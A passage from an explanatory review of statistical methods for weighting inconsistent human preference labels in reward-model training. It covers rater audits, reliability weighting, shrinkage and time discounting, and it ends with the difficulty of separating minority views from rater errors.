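| Repeats, one answer "much better" | 73.9% | 69.1% | About 540 |
| Repeats, one answer "slightly better" | 58.6% | 56.9% | About 5,100 |

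In Liu and colleagues' model, close pairs weaken only the expert audit, because δ is the same for every pair. They set δ at 0.02 in their main economic calculations and tried values up to 0.20. The last two rows instead use data from the ten people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* who compared the same answers three days apart, assuming they were always careful. These people's consistency implies a δ of about 0.5 when one answer was much better and 0.8 when it was only slightly better. Ten people are too few to establish that raters waver more over close pairs, but if raters do, repeats lose most of their advantage where the expert audit is weakest.

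Using public preference data, Liu and colleagues calculate that an expert audit would take roughly 100 to 500 labels per rater on three of four datasets, even if the auditor knew exactly how popular each answer was. If a rater produces 1,000 labels a week and the company checks weekly, experts would have to check roughly 10 to 50 percent of the rater's work, enough that the company could reasonably have them do the rating instead. These figures come from formulas and simulation, not from audits of actual raters.

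The researchers also propose tying pay to the result. In theory, paying in proportion to the share of consistent repeats brings a company closer to its ideal outcome than paying a single bonus for passing a threshold. With n repeats, the shortfall shrinks as 1/n under proportional pay but only as 1/√(n log n) under the bonus. However, raters in the model can only judge carefully or flip a coin. A real rater could earn the full amount by always choosing the longer answer, which takes little effort and is perfectly consistent.

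### Weighting the labels in training

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) apply Dawid and Skene's full method to preference labels and train a policy on the result, an approach they call reliability-guided preference optimization. One of their human-labelled datasets, MultiPref, has 10,461 pairs judged by 227 identifiable people. The other, a part of HelpSteer2, has 11,824 pairs but no rater identities, so the researchers treat the first label listed for each pair as coming from one rater, the second as coming from another, and so on. Only MultiPref can therefore be used to estimate how reliable each person is.

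The first step infers whether A is better, B is better or the two are tied, and drops the ties. The second gives more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agree. If P is the reliability-weighted share of votes for A, leaving out votes for a tie, the weight is

(tanh(1 − H) + 1) / 2, where H = −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P)

A unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88, while a pair on which five equally reliable raters split 3 to 2 gets 0.51, more than half as much.

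The baseline counted every rater's vote equally and trained on the winning choice. Huang and colleagues compared the two approaches on two small open models, using DPO and the related methods SimPO and IPO for training. The table gives some of the win rates against older versions of GPT-4 on the benchmarks AlpacaEval 2 (corrected for answer length) and Arena-Hard.

| Labels | Model and training method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
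|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Llama 3 8B, DPO | 35.6% → 38.3% | 43.7% → 46.6% |
| MultiPref | Qwen2.5 7B, DPO | 50.8% → 52.0% | 78.2% → 77.1% |
| MultiPref | Qwen2.5 7B, SimPO | 73.1% → 80.1% | 82.8% → 85.2% |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama 3 8B, SimPO | 28.6% → 40.3% | 6.1% → 26.1% |

With the uncorrected AlpacaEval scores included, win rates rose in 32 of 36 comparisons, 15 of them significantly, and fell slightly in four. The largest gains came where the original training method had performed very badly. The Llama model in the last row won 36.9% of the time on Arena-Hard before any of this training, which was better than it did even with the improved method. Language models pick the winners on both benchmarks, so the scores don't show whether people would prefer the new policies.

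It is also unclear how much the reliability estimates contributed. The method classified 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% under equal voting, which left about 1,750 fewer pairs for training. Some of the gain may come from leaving out contested pairs. When Huang and colleagues instead dropped the pairs on which raters reported the least confidence, the Llama model's Arena-Hard score rose from 43.7% to 45.2%, about half of the full method's gain, although its AlpacaEval score improved much less. A fairer comparison would drop the same number of pairs, choosing those on which raters were most evenly split.

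### Pulling uncertain estimates towards the group

The lowest reliability scores in MultiPref mostly belonged to people who had labelled very few pairs, so those scores are weak evidence of how well they judge. The usual statistical remedy is shrinkage, which moves each person's estimate towards the group average, and moves it further when there is less data on that person.

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applies it to raters who give numerical scores. Each rater gets a personal correction to the reward model's prediction:

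score = α × reward + β

The offset β is higher for a generous rater, and the slope α is higher for one who spreads scores widely. Raj first fits both numbers to each person's own ratings, then moves each towards the group's value. The individual estimate keeps a weight of

ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

where τ² is the variance of the true values across raters and V is the sampling variance of this rater's estimate. Suppose that offsets typically vary by 10 points between raters, that single ratings vary by 20 points around a rater's norm, and that one rater seems 12 points harsher than average. After four ratings, V is 400 / 4 = 100 and ω is 0.5, so the correction is 6 points. After 40 ratings, it is about 11.

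Compared with one correction for everybody, the corrections reduced the typical prediction error on the ratings of 1,394 people in PRISM from 25.5 to 23.3 points on the 100-point scale, or by 8.58%, and by 9.66% on PluriHarms. Both datasets contain ratings from real people. The gain on PRISM was still 7.55% when Raj fitted the corrections to earlier ratings and tested them on later ones, but the PRISM task was short, so we can infer little from this about drift over months.

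Shrinkage accounts for a small part of the gain, since individual corrections without it reduced the error by 7.02%. It matters more for people with few ratings. With about five or more ratings per person, shrunken corrections beat the common correction, while unshrunken ones needed about 20 to match it. With about three ratings per person, even the shrunken corrections did worse than the common one. On MultiPref, where raters give ordered preferences instead of scores out of 100, the gain was only 0.47%.

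The corrections don't change which of two answers the reward model scores higher for a given rater, because shifting or stretching a scale preserves their order, so accuracy on pairs stayed at 68.34%. As with severity in exam marking, a project that collects only choices has less need for these corrections. Raj also used the corrected rewards to relabel PRISM pairs and trained new policies on them with DPO. This raised accuracy on pairs from unseen raters by 12.9 percentage points for a Mistral model and by 8.8 for a Llama model, though the Llama figure comes from a single run.

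### Discounting old labels

None of these methods accounts for when a rater gave a label. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025; first posted in 2024) assumes that preferences change and that the model should match the latest ones. Its method multiplies each label's contribution to DPO training by γ raised to the power of the label's age in time steps. With γ = 0.95, a label 20 steps old has 0.36 times the weight of a new one, and the latest 14 steps carry about half the total weight.

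All the drift in their experiments was artificial. In one experiment, they spread survey questions over 100 steps and gradually changed the preferred answers from those typical of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. Ordinary DPO then predicted about 55% of the final preferences correctly, while the discounted version predicted more than 60%. In other experiments, one reward model supplied the early labels and a different one supplied the later labels. The discounted version's advantage there reached about 20 points when the switch came late and affected most pairs, because ordinary DPO mainly learned the old preferences. In a test without any change, the two methods did equally well.

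The method works as intended if the newest labels are the right ones. Suppose instead that raters judge the Ramaphosa pair soundly for 80 steps and then, under a tighter deadline, favour confident answers for the last 20. With equal weights, the correct answer wins 63.9% of the comparisons and its learned advantage is 0.57, so the reward still favours it, though less strongly than before the change. With γ = 0.95, the last 20 steps carry 65% of the weight, the correct answer's share falls to 43%, and its advantage becomes −0.27, which means the reward now favours the other answer.

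A developer can't tell from dates alone whether to discount old labels or new ones. Early labels may well deserve less weight if the raters started out untrained, and later labels may deserve less if deadlines have tightened. To find out, the developer could have experts check the facts in response pairs that raters judged differently early and late in the project.

### Error or legitimate disagreement

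The main objection to weighting raters by agreement is that it can't distinguish a minority view from a mistake. Suppose everyone picks the majority's preferred answer 90% of the time on four fifths of the pairs. The remaining fifth concern how blunt an answer should be, and on these a minority picks the opposite answer 90% of the time. Measured against the majority, these raters are 74% accurate overall and get a weight of 1.05 instead of 2.20. They lose more than half their influence on every subject, including those where they judge as well as anyone else. If all the pairs concerned bluntness, their weight would be negative, and their votes for a blunt answer would count as evidence for a gentle one.

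Huang and colleagues reply that their inferred preference is a statistical summary and isn't meant to impose one objectively correct answer. Dropping ties offers some protection, since the policy doesn't learn a bare majority's view on an evenly split question. But it doesn't learn the minority's view either, so its behaviour on that question will depend on its earlier training and the other pairs it learned from. Where the minority is small, the pair stays in the training data and the policy learns the majority's preference.

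Another reply, proposed in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), is to multiply each rater's contribution to the reward model's training by a score for how consistent the rater is with themselves. The score could combine consistency over time, across different wordings and across different orders of the answers. The paper also proposes dividing the variation in labels into an artifact part, estimated from raters who contradict themselves, and a preference part, estimated from raters who are consistent but differ from others. A rater who consistently disagrees with others keeps full weight under this scheme, but so does one who consistently prefers broken web links. Filtering by a poor measure of consistency can also shift the labels, as it would have in PluriHarms.

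Shrinkage preserves some of each rater's differences but reduces them most for raters with the fewest ratings. Raj found that it helped 71.9% of raters and hurt 28.1%. If people from under-represented groups have given fewer ratings, shrinkage will remove more of what distinguishes them, so Raj recommends auditing minority raters separately wherever unusual views matter to a decision. Demographic categories would be a poor substitute for individual estimates. Of six traits tested in PRISM, only gender was clearly related to a rater's offset, and it explained less than 2% of the variation.

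Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk draw on research showing that differences between raters often follow a pattern rather than being random. A pattern is a reason to examine the labels before discarding them, but it doesn't make them legitimate, since raters under the same strain could also produce one. A developer can check whether the dissenting raters also make factual errors, such as choosing the wrong president. But if they differ only on how blunt to be with a grieving user, estimates of reliability can't settle whose preference the model should follow.
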